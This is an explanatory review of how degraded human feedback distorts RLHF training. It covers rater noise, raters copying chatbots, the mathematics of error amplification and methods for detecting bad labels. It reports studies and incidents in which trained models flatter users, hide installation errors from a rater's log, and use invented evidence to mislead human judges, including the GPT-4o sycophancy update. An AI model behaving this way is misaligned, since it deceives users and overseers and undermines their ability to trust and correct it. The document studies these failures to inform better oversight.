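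The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, the AI matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for majority votes.

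The AI was more accurate than the raters' majority vote overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. A rater who copied the AI on every sentence would therefore be more accurate overall but less accurate on these 280. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the raters' vote when it wasn't raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

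Jain and colleagues then gave raters ten versions of the AI's help. Verdicts, explanations and confidence scores led raters to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the raters again judged only the 280 hardest sentences, their accuracy must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

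A likely reason is that a rater shown a quotation doesn't have to search for the evidence but still has to judge it, whereas a rater shown a verdict may not read the evidence at all. The AI still chooses which quotations to show, so a rater who relies on them may never see a source that contradicts them.

As raters gained practice, search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that pushed raters towards an answer became harmful. A developer who tests a tool on new raters and then leaves it in place for months could miss when it starts to make raters' judgments worse.

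### Raters who consult a chatbot privately

A rater can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and ask which is better. Being paid per task makes this tempting. Reports of cheating among people hired to train OpenAI's models show that it happens, but they don't establish how often.

A chatbot that raters consult on their own can explain an unfamiliar term or spot an arithmetic slip, and on many questions it will be right more often than the rater. But it gives a verdict and an explanation, and that kind of help led raters in the DeepMind experiments to rely on AI too much. The developer also can't compare the rating with the chatbot's suggestion, as it could if it had supplied the suggestion itself. And if the chatbot is closely related to the model being trained, the model may in effect be grading itself.

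A minority of raters who copy the same chatbot can change a majority vote. Suppose raters working alone are right 75% of the time, but 40% of raters copy the chatbot. On items the chatbot gets wrong, only 45% of raters will be right, assuming people find those items no harder than others. A majority vote of seven raters will then be right about 39% of the time on those items, compared with 93% if nobody had copied.

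Average accuracy could still rise. If raters working alone are right 75% of the time and the chatbot is right 88% of the time, average accuracy rises to 80% when 40% of raters copy the chatbot. Raters would also agree more often, because those who copy the chatbot would give the same answer. Both measures would improve, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes would come from the chatbot.

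## What training does with distorted judgments

Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over many judgments, but the errors they share remain in the data. Training can then amplify these shared errors, so the model makes them far more often than one would expect from the raters' choices.

### Random flips

Suppose that a share p of careful raters would prefer output A to output B, and that random slips reverse each choice with probability e. Votes for A then come from raters who prefer A and don't slip, and from raters who prefer B and do. A's share of the recorded choices is

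p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of choices flip, A's recorded share is 74%. If only 40% prefer A, it is 44%. A flip rate of e multiplies each share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 here. As long as e is below one half, the output that most raters prefer still gets most of the recorded choices.

If a fraction e of raters' choices flip at random, and e is below one half, a reward model fitted to those choices still ranks the outputs correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 20% flip rate reduces the gap for a 90% preference from 2.2 to 1.0. Small gaps are harder to measure, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of choices flip, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

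Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect trained models. They used a small language model (770 million parameters) and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a chat assistant. They used a larger model's preferences as the correct labels, which let them add wrong labels at any rate they chose. They then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and counted how often the trained model's outputs beat the starting model's.

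Below a 30% error rate, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%, but did harm at 50%, where the labels held no information. The losses may grow because, under the formula, going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences on one test were wrong, so some human feedback may already be close to the range where additional errors do the most damage.

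A developer may not notice the loss, because reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in a public set of comparisons and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected outputs halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. If a reward model fitted the recorded shares exactly, the gap would halve when 25% of the labels were flipped, or sooner, so the larger model probably didn't fit them closely.

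Other experiments found that reward models' accuracy is robust to random errors in the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random noise in a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held up until many labels were wrong, although the models' confidence changed.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The choices got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. But the flawed reward model's score for the winning answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scoring method, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only that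 score would see what looked like steady progress.

Asking raters to review their choices may not remove the flips. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it described Lucifer as a planet.

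### Where the errors fall

Raters are most likely to make mistakes when two outputs are close, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much this matters. Gao and colleagues tested noise that affected close pairs most and found that it did about as much harm as uniform noise at the same overall rate. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact.

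The two experiments changed close pairs in different ways. Gao and colleagues' noise made the labels on close pairs more random, but the better output was still slightly more likely to be preferred. Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, so e was 100% for them even though it was 30% overall. A low average error rate is therefore not very reassuring if raters are wrong more than half of the time about one kind of item. This doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little harm, but Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns.

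Errors that follow a simple rule can defeat a method built to cope with wrong labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained models on comparisons in which some labels were flipped, either at random or to favour shorter answers. At length-based flip rates of 20% and above, a version of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Unlike random flips, length-based flips give a model a consistent rule that is easy to learn.

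### A shared error in numbers

Suppose that a true answer is better than a false one by 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale. Careful raters would choose it 73% of the time. Now suppose that the false answer sounds more confident, and that this adds 1.5 units to its appeal. The true answer is then 0.5 units behind, and raters choose it

1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 38%

of the time. More labels only make this figure more precise. With 100 labels, the true answer's share would usually fall between 28% and 47%. With 10,000 labels, it would fall between 37% and 39%, and the developer would have very strong evidence for the wrong ranking.

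The ranking reverses only if the error is common enough. If confidence sways half of the raters and the rest judge carefully, 55% of all choices favour the true answer, and the reward model still scores it 0.2 units higher. The false answer moves ahead once confidence sways about 65% of raters. A shared error can therefore grow for some time without changing the ranking, until a small further increase reverses it.

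### How training enlarges the error

In the last step of RLHF, the model learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is the average of

score − b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where b is the size of the penalty. At the optimum, this expression has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to that answer would raise the average. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(score/b), and an answer with a 0.5-point advantage has its odds multiplied by exp(0.5/b).

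With b = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. If the starting model gave the false answer one time in ten, the odds of that answer rise from 1:9 to about 16:1. The table shows how often the model gives the false answer after training with different penalties. The last column assumes confidence did not sway raters, so the true answer leads by 1 unit.

| Penalty (b) | Multiplier for the false answer's odds | False answers, distorted scores | False answers, undistorted scores |
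|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 0.0005% |

Raters chose the false answer 62% of the time, but with b = 0.1 the trained model gives it 94% of the time. The 94% is an ideal end point, and real training may stop before reaching it. The same multiplication also makes RLHF useful, because it nearly eliminates false answers when the scores are right.

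If confidence instead has no effect but 20% of choices flip at random, the true answer's lead shrinks from 1 unit to 0.57. With b = 0.1, training still reduces false answers to about 0.04%. A developer can compensate for a smaller lead by lowering the penalty, but this makes the result worse when the ranking is wrong.

Even a slight shared preference can have a large effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same mathematics to their hypothesis about distressed raters. In their illustrative example, strain raises the chance that a rater chooses the warmer reply from 50% to 53%, which gives that reply an advantage of 0.12 units. With b = 0.1, training would multiply its odds by 3.3, raising its share from half of all replies to 77%.

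A large workforce may offer less protection against distorted judgments than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared conditions create a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. Together, their judgments are then only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI feedback. Independence alone wouldn't solve the problem, since raters who never meet can still share a bias.

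### When training increases flattery

Real prompts have many possible answers rather than one true and one false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They divide the starting model's answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. If endorsing answers make up a share q before training, the change in that share is

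q(1 − q) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

Here M₁ is the average of exp(score/b) among endorsing answers, M₀ is the average among the others, and M is the average among all answers. Agreement rises if M₁ is larger than M₀. When the penalty is large and training changes little, this condition reduces to endorsing answers having a higher average score. Because of the factor q(1 − q), a model that almost never endorses the belief before training will change little unless the difference in scores is very large.

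As the penalty shrinks, the highest scores have more influence on training. Suppose a model endorses the belief half of the time. Every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, and with b = 2 training lowers agreement to 45%. But with b = 0.5, training favors the charming answers so strongly that agreement rises to 85%. A developer who saw flattery fall under a larger penalty could not assume that it would keep falling under a smaller one.

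Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. A reward model can learn to favour endorsing or correcting answers only from comparisons between the two. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers get the higher average score when the log-odds of raters choosing them in these comparisons are positive on average. Raters can therefore choose endorsing answers in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours corrections. Suppose they prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so corrections get the higher average score.

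To measure how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake, one study added a wrong guess to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

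They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average, and reduced agreement on the other prompts. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is good evidence that the scores predict how behaviour will change, but weaker evidence that raters are to blame. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could give a well-written endorsement a higher score even if its raters never rewarded flattery. Corrections also scored higher on most prompts, so the effect of training depends on which questions users ask.

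Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. In the example with b = 0.5, the penalty would be 0.86 points. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they do not test it. The correction would also require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it.

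### Raters who see only part of what happened

Besides flattering the rater or the user, a model can gain a high score by controlling what the rater finds out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI agent whose rater sees only a log of its work. The rater judges the work by its expected value, given what they believe probably happened. Training then favours whatever looks best in the log.

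In one example, an agent has to install software and can hide any error messages. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. The table adds illustrative numbers. A successful installation is worth 10 points, a failed one −5 and a skipped one 0. Half of all attempts fail, and hiding errors subtracts 1 point because it makes later repairs harder.

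| What the agent does | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The trusting rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, and the suspicious rater thinks the chance is 90%. Training on the trusting rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, a rater would have to put the chance above 83% to prevent this.

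More suspicion can make a rater's feedback worse. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation will reward the agent for producing the unwanted log.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, at least one of these two failures occurs whenever training produces behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse. The apparent value of an agent's behaviour equals its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the rater's average underestimate. Apparent value minus true value must therefore be larger for the trained behaviour than for the best behaviour. This can happen because the rater overestimates the trained behaviour more, which they call deceptive inflation. It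 can also happen because the rater underestimates it less, at a cost in real value, which they call overjustification. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and doesn't imply intent.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, training that reaches its optimum, and a log that depends only on what happened, without random gaps. It doesn't show how often real agents behave this way. Lang and colleagues' experiments were small simulations with an artificial rater. In all four cases they report, ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. When they gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer would have for real raters, it succeeded in three cases, one of them by luck.

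### A test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The tasks were to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the answers, and to write short programs. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had a time limit of 3 minutes. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had a limit of 10 minutes.

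The experiments used three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the coding task, a program earned the third reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people wrote in a pilot study. The table compares judgments before and after training.

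| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Actual correctness hardly improved. According to the paper's summary, the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for code. These are percentage points, and in relative terms both rates rose by about 60%. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

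Judges put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and used invented evidence that looked more convincing. Its faulty programs had a more tangled structure, and some passed every test that a judge wrote.

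In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. The false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase.

### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the models very little chance of answering correctly. The reward models never received the stories, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The model under training received only the opening of each story. The researchers used GPT-4o to check these shortened stories, and it classified about 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

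They then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about half to over 70%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

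The critics repeated only one of the three training set-ups. They showed that training can improve accuracy when the models have the text, but they did not repeat the human study, so their result does not show whether people would find the remaining mistakes easier to catch. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the code experiment were cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the effect.

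The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every argument against a long story. They also said that they never told the model they trained to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that many developers have to shorten texts too. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't mention these choices, and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

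The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Raters often lack the evidence they need, as Lang and colleagues assume, but a developer has little reason to withhold it from the model that has to answer. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when nothing in training rewards the truth than of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. This criticism applies less to the code result, but that result relies on ten students and an automatic reward that only imitated human judgment.

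### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users. They consider the evidence weaker for training on paid raters' judgments.

Flattery probably sways users more than paid raters, because users often judge replies about themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that models become more flattering when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. If they are right, the risk would also apply to paid raters who write their own prompts.

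The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company says the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later said that the update combined several changes, including the new reward from users' clicks, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. Together, the company said, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

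To see how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 1.5 points above. The flattering answer is 0.125 points behind overall if user feedback has 35% of the total weight, and 0.125 points ahead if it has 45%. With b = 0.1, training would cut the odds of flattery by about 70% in the first case and multiply them by 3.5 in the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

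OpenAI's account is its own early assessment, and no published experiment isolates the effect of user feedback. The company says only that this feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the change. It also says that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as the training. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. If users enjoy flattery, it will raise the reward in training and also improve the results of such a test. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

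Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. Two days after completing the rollout, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

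## Detecting degraded feedback

Checks on raters can share the weaknesses of the judgments they test, as OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update did. Most checks measure whether raters are consistent with themselves or with one another, so they can miss errors that raters make consistently.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Guessing, and errors that the gold items provoke | Errors that the gold items don't provoke | Experts to settle the answers, and paid judgments that add no new labels |
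| Repeat items | Random choices | Stable biases | One extra judgment per repeat |
| Swapped order | A habit of picking one side | Biases tied to the output, such as its length | Nothing if the form already shuffles sides |
| Response times | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the outputs | Slow but careless work | A log of times |
| Agreement between raters | Raters out of line with the rest | Errors most raters share | At least two judgments per item |
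| Drift within a shift | Changes as the hours pass | Errors present from the start | Timestamps and shuffled items |

### Gold items

A gold item works best when raters can't recognise it. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that raters can easily spot attention checks such as "What is the third word on this page?" and pass them while doing the real task badly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared two kinds of gold item in an experiment with 90 online raters. One kind stated which option to select, and the other looked like an ordinary comparison but had a clear answer. Raters who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking items.

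To find comparisons with clear answers with little effort, the researchers used a reward model to select those it scored with the most certainty. On most of the six datasets, the model's preference matched the recorded human choice in over 90% of the most certain tenth. Such items can expose guessing, but they are a poor way to find errors that raters share. If the reward model was trained on feedback from raters who favoured long answers, some of its "right" answers may simply be the longer ones, and a careful rater would be marked wrong on those items. The researchers suggest that experts review the items before use.

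*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. A rater who is right 80% of the time will typically score from 66% to 94% on them, so 32 items can identify most raters who guess, but not a rater who has slipped from 80% to 75%. When the pool is small, raters see the same items again and warn one another. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different checks to keep raters from memorising them. The mix of gold items can also shift raters' thresholds for reporting a fault.

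Some developers also ask raters to give written reasons for their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large preference dataset, required them for 28% of judgments in its main phase. It removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed its checks, on grounds that included copied text and suspected use of AI. Written reasons can expose such cheating, but they are weak evidence that a rater considered the choice carefully. When experimenters showed raters an answer they had rejected and presented it as the one they had picked, most defended it without noticing the switch.

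### Repeat items and swapped order

Repeat items don't need a right answer, which makes them useful for matters of taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the usual practice of having an expert recheck some of a rater's work. In the paper's model, a rater judges a share h of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest.

agreement with the expert = ½ + ½ × c × h

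agreement with oneself = ½ + ½ × (1 − δ) × h

Here c measures how closely careful people's preferences match, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If 70% of careful people, experts included, prefer the same output, c is only 0.16. A rater who is always careful will then agree with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons will agree 56.4% of the time. With δ at 0.2, the same two raters will repeat their choices 90% and 82% of the time. By a standard calculation, a developer would need nearly 6,000 expert checks to tell the two raters apart, but only about 100 repeat items.

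Real comparisons are often clearer than that, but on three of the four datasets studied, an ideal tester who knew what share of people preferred each output would still need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per rater. A company that could afford that much expert time might as well have the experts do the rating.

The advantage of repeat items depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer output will repeat every choice and score 100%, higher than the careful rater in the example. Consistent raters can also disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. All repeat scores were within one point of the originals, but different raters' overall scores correlated at only 0.47.

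A changed answer doesn't show which answer was better. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored the same texts again. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than each person's second scores did with their own first scores. The two may have come to understand the task in the same way. But the first scores had differed widely on many of these texts, and extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second try.

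A rater who always picks the left output will look perfectly consistent on a repeated comparison unless the sides are swapped. If the form already shuffles the sides, a developer can look for this habit without repeats by checking how often each rater picks the left output. Over 400 comparisons, a rater with no side preference should pick it roughly 45% to 55% of the time.

### Response times, agreement and drift

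Response times are useful mainly for finding judgments that nobody could have made properly in the time taken. A rater who compares two 500-word answers in 20 seconds would have to read 3,000 words a minute. When the rater did have enough time, response time is a poor indicator of how carefully they worked. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the spread of times was almost the same for tweets on which their three raters agreed as for tweets on which they disagreed.

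*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see which parts of a comparison they read. Raters agreed less on comparisons that took them a long time, probably because those were harder, but agreed more when they reread a response. Rereading may therefore be a better sign of care than time spent, although raters most often went back to the response they ended up choosing and rarely to the prompt.

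A steady pace is weak evidence that a rater is reading carefully. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* kept the data of a very fast rater partly because the rater's speed hardly changed over 60 pairs of stories. A steady speed argues against fatigue during the task, but a rater who skims from the start could be just as steady.

Measuring agreement between raters identifies people whose judgments differ from the others', but a high agreement rate can mislead when faults are rare. If two raters each flag 4% of answers as faulty and only half of each rater's flags coincide, they still agree on 96% of answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.48. *Counting on Consensus* recommends reporting margins of error with such measures and looking at where raters disagree.

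Measuring agreement on a single comparison takes many judgments. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when between 30% and 70% of people prefer an output, estimating that share to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 judgments.

An average over a whole project can also hide a decline. The three students who labelled tweets in Setswana had an overall kappa of 0.76, which is "excellent" under a common guideline, even though their agreement fell steeply over the project. To detect drift within a shift, a developer has to compare judgments by hours worked and shuffle the items so that the later ones aren't harder. One rater sees too few gold items in an hour to reveal a decline, but if 100 raters each judge ten in their first hour and ten in their last, the developer has 1,000 judgments from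 each period. The comparison should include only raters who worked both hours, because those who tire may leave early.

### The Dawid–Skene method

When several raters judge each item, a developer can estimate how reliable they are without any gold items. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

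The method gives each rater an error table, which lists how likely the rater is to give each rating for each true label. A rater who is reluctant to report faults might flag 24% of faulty answers and 1.3% of good ones. A flag from this rater is strong evidence of a fault, because faulty answers are about 18 times as likely to be flagged as good ones. Approval is only weak evidence that an answer is good, since the rater also approves 76% of faulty answers.

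Nobody knows the true labels or the error tables at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It usually begins by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting each rater's errors. It then uses the error tables to recalculate the probability of each label:

P(true label is t) ∝ (share of items with label t) × (chance of rater 1's answer if t is true) × (chance of rater 2's answer if t is true) × …

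The algorithm updates the error tables from these probabilities, counting an item partly towards each label it might have, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge the same 1,000 comparisons. They all agree on 470. Rater 1 is outvoted on 110, rater 2 on 210, and rater 3 on another 210. If the form randomizes which side each response appears on, and raters err equally often whichever side the better response is on, each rater's error table reduces to one number, the rater's accuracy.

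If we treat the majority as the truth, rater 1 is right 89% of the time and the other two raters are each right 79% of the time. Rater 1 disagrees with both of them on 110 comparisons. The probability that rater 1 is right and both others are wrong is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The probability that rater 1 is wrong and both others are right is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. When rater 1 disagrees with both others, the chance that rater 1 is right is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.

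| Round | Accuracy of rater 1 | Accuracy of raters 2 and 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The algorithm ends up choosing rater 1's answer even when both other raters disagree. It does this because rater 1 agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 58% of the time. If the raters make independent mistakes, the best explanation is that rater 1 is usually right.

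The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that the quality of its result is hard to characterise in general. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the method also assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout. A rater who is accurate in the morning and careless by evening gets a single table that fits neither period. With enough data, a developer could estimate a separate table for each part of the shift.

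### When most raters share an error

The more serious weakness is the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose a false answer sounds more confident than the true one in 30% of comparisons, and three raters are each right 90% of the time on the other 70%. The table shows what happens as the confident tone sways the raters more strongly.

| Accuracy when the false answer sounds confident | True overall accuracy | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy estimated by Dawid–Skene |
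|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no effect) | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% | 72% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| 5% | 65% | 85% | 92% |

True accuracy falls with each row of the table. Agreement falls at first, while the raters are divided, then rises above its starting level as they make the same mistake. Judged by agreement, the raters look better in the last row than when tone had no effect on them.

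The method can also underrate a rater who isn't swayed by a confident tone. Suppose one of the three raters in the last row is replaced by someone who is right 90% of the time regardless of tone. The new rater often disagrees with the other two, so the algorithm estimates the new rater's accuracy at 64% and the others' at 92%, when the true figures are 90% and 65%. Adding more raters who are swayed by tone would not correct this. Gold items would help because their true labels are fixed in advance, but only if they include false answers that sound confident.

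### Training on weighted judgments

Some training methods use estimates of reliability to weight each judgment. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents one called RGPO. RGPO first runs the Dawid–Skene method with three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) and drops comparisons that come out as ties. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

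The weighting is fairly mild. In the version the researchers compared with other weighting formulas, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51, more than half as much.

The disagreement in their data came from human raters rather than simulation. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The dataset from HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but no rater identities, so the researchers treated all first judgments as one rater's, all second judgments as another's, and so on. They trained two models with three methods on each dataset and scored the results on two public benchmarks, using three measures in all.

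RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. With ordinary DPO on MultiPref, it raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on a length-adjusted benchmark. Most of that gain came from the new labels, since the win rate was 37.5% without the extra weighting and 35.8% without the new labels. AI models judge the answers in these benchmarks, so the gains don't show that RGPO removed errors that raters and AI judges share.

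On MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few comparisons, so their scores were unstable. A company that dismissed raters because of such scores could lose good new ones.

Other methods use the model being trained to help judge the labels. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance that a recorded choice is correct from the rater's estimated reliability and the model's preference. If the rater is 90% reliable but the model gives the chosen output only a 5% chance of being better, the choice has a 32% chance of being correct, and training mostly favours the rejected output. On MultiPref, this method raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. The researchers also added simulated errors to other data and found that the estimated reliabilities tracked the true ones closely. But they acknowledge that a badly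 misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. For example, if the model already favours confident answers, the method might discount labels from the few raters who checked those answers.

These methods can do little when each comparison has only one judgment and the outputs are close. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a tester who knows the true score gap and has to decide whether someone reversed the label. If reversed and unreversed labels are equally common, the tester will be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)). This is 12% for a gap of 2, 27% for a gap of 1 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. In their training experiments, the researchers artificially flipped 10–30% of labels. Their method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew, but those experiments provide little evidence about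 errors that raters share.

### Assigning rating conditions at random

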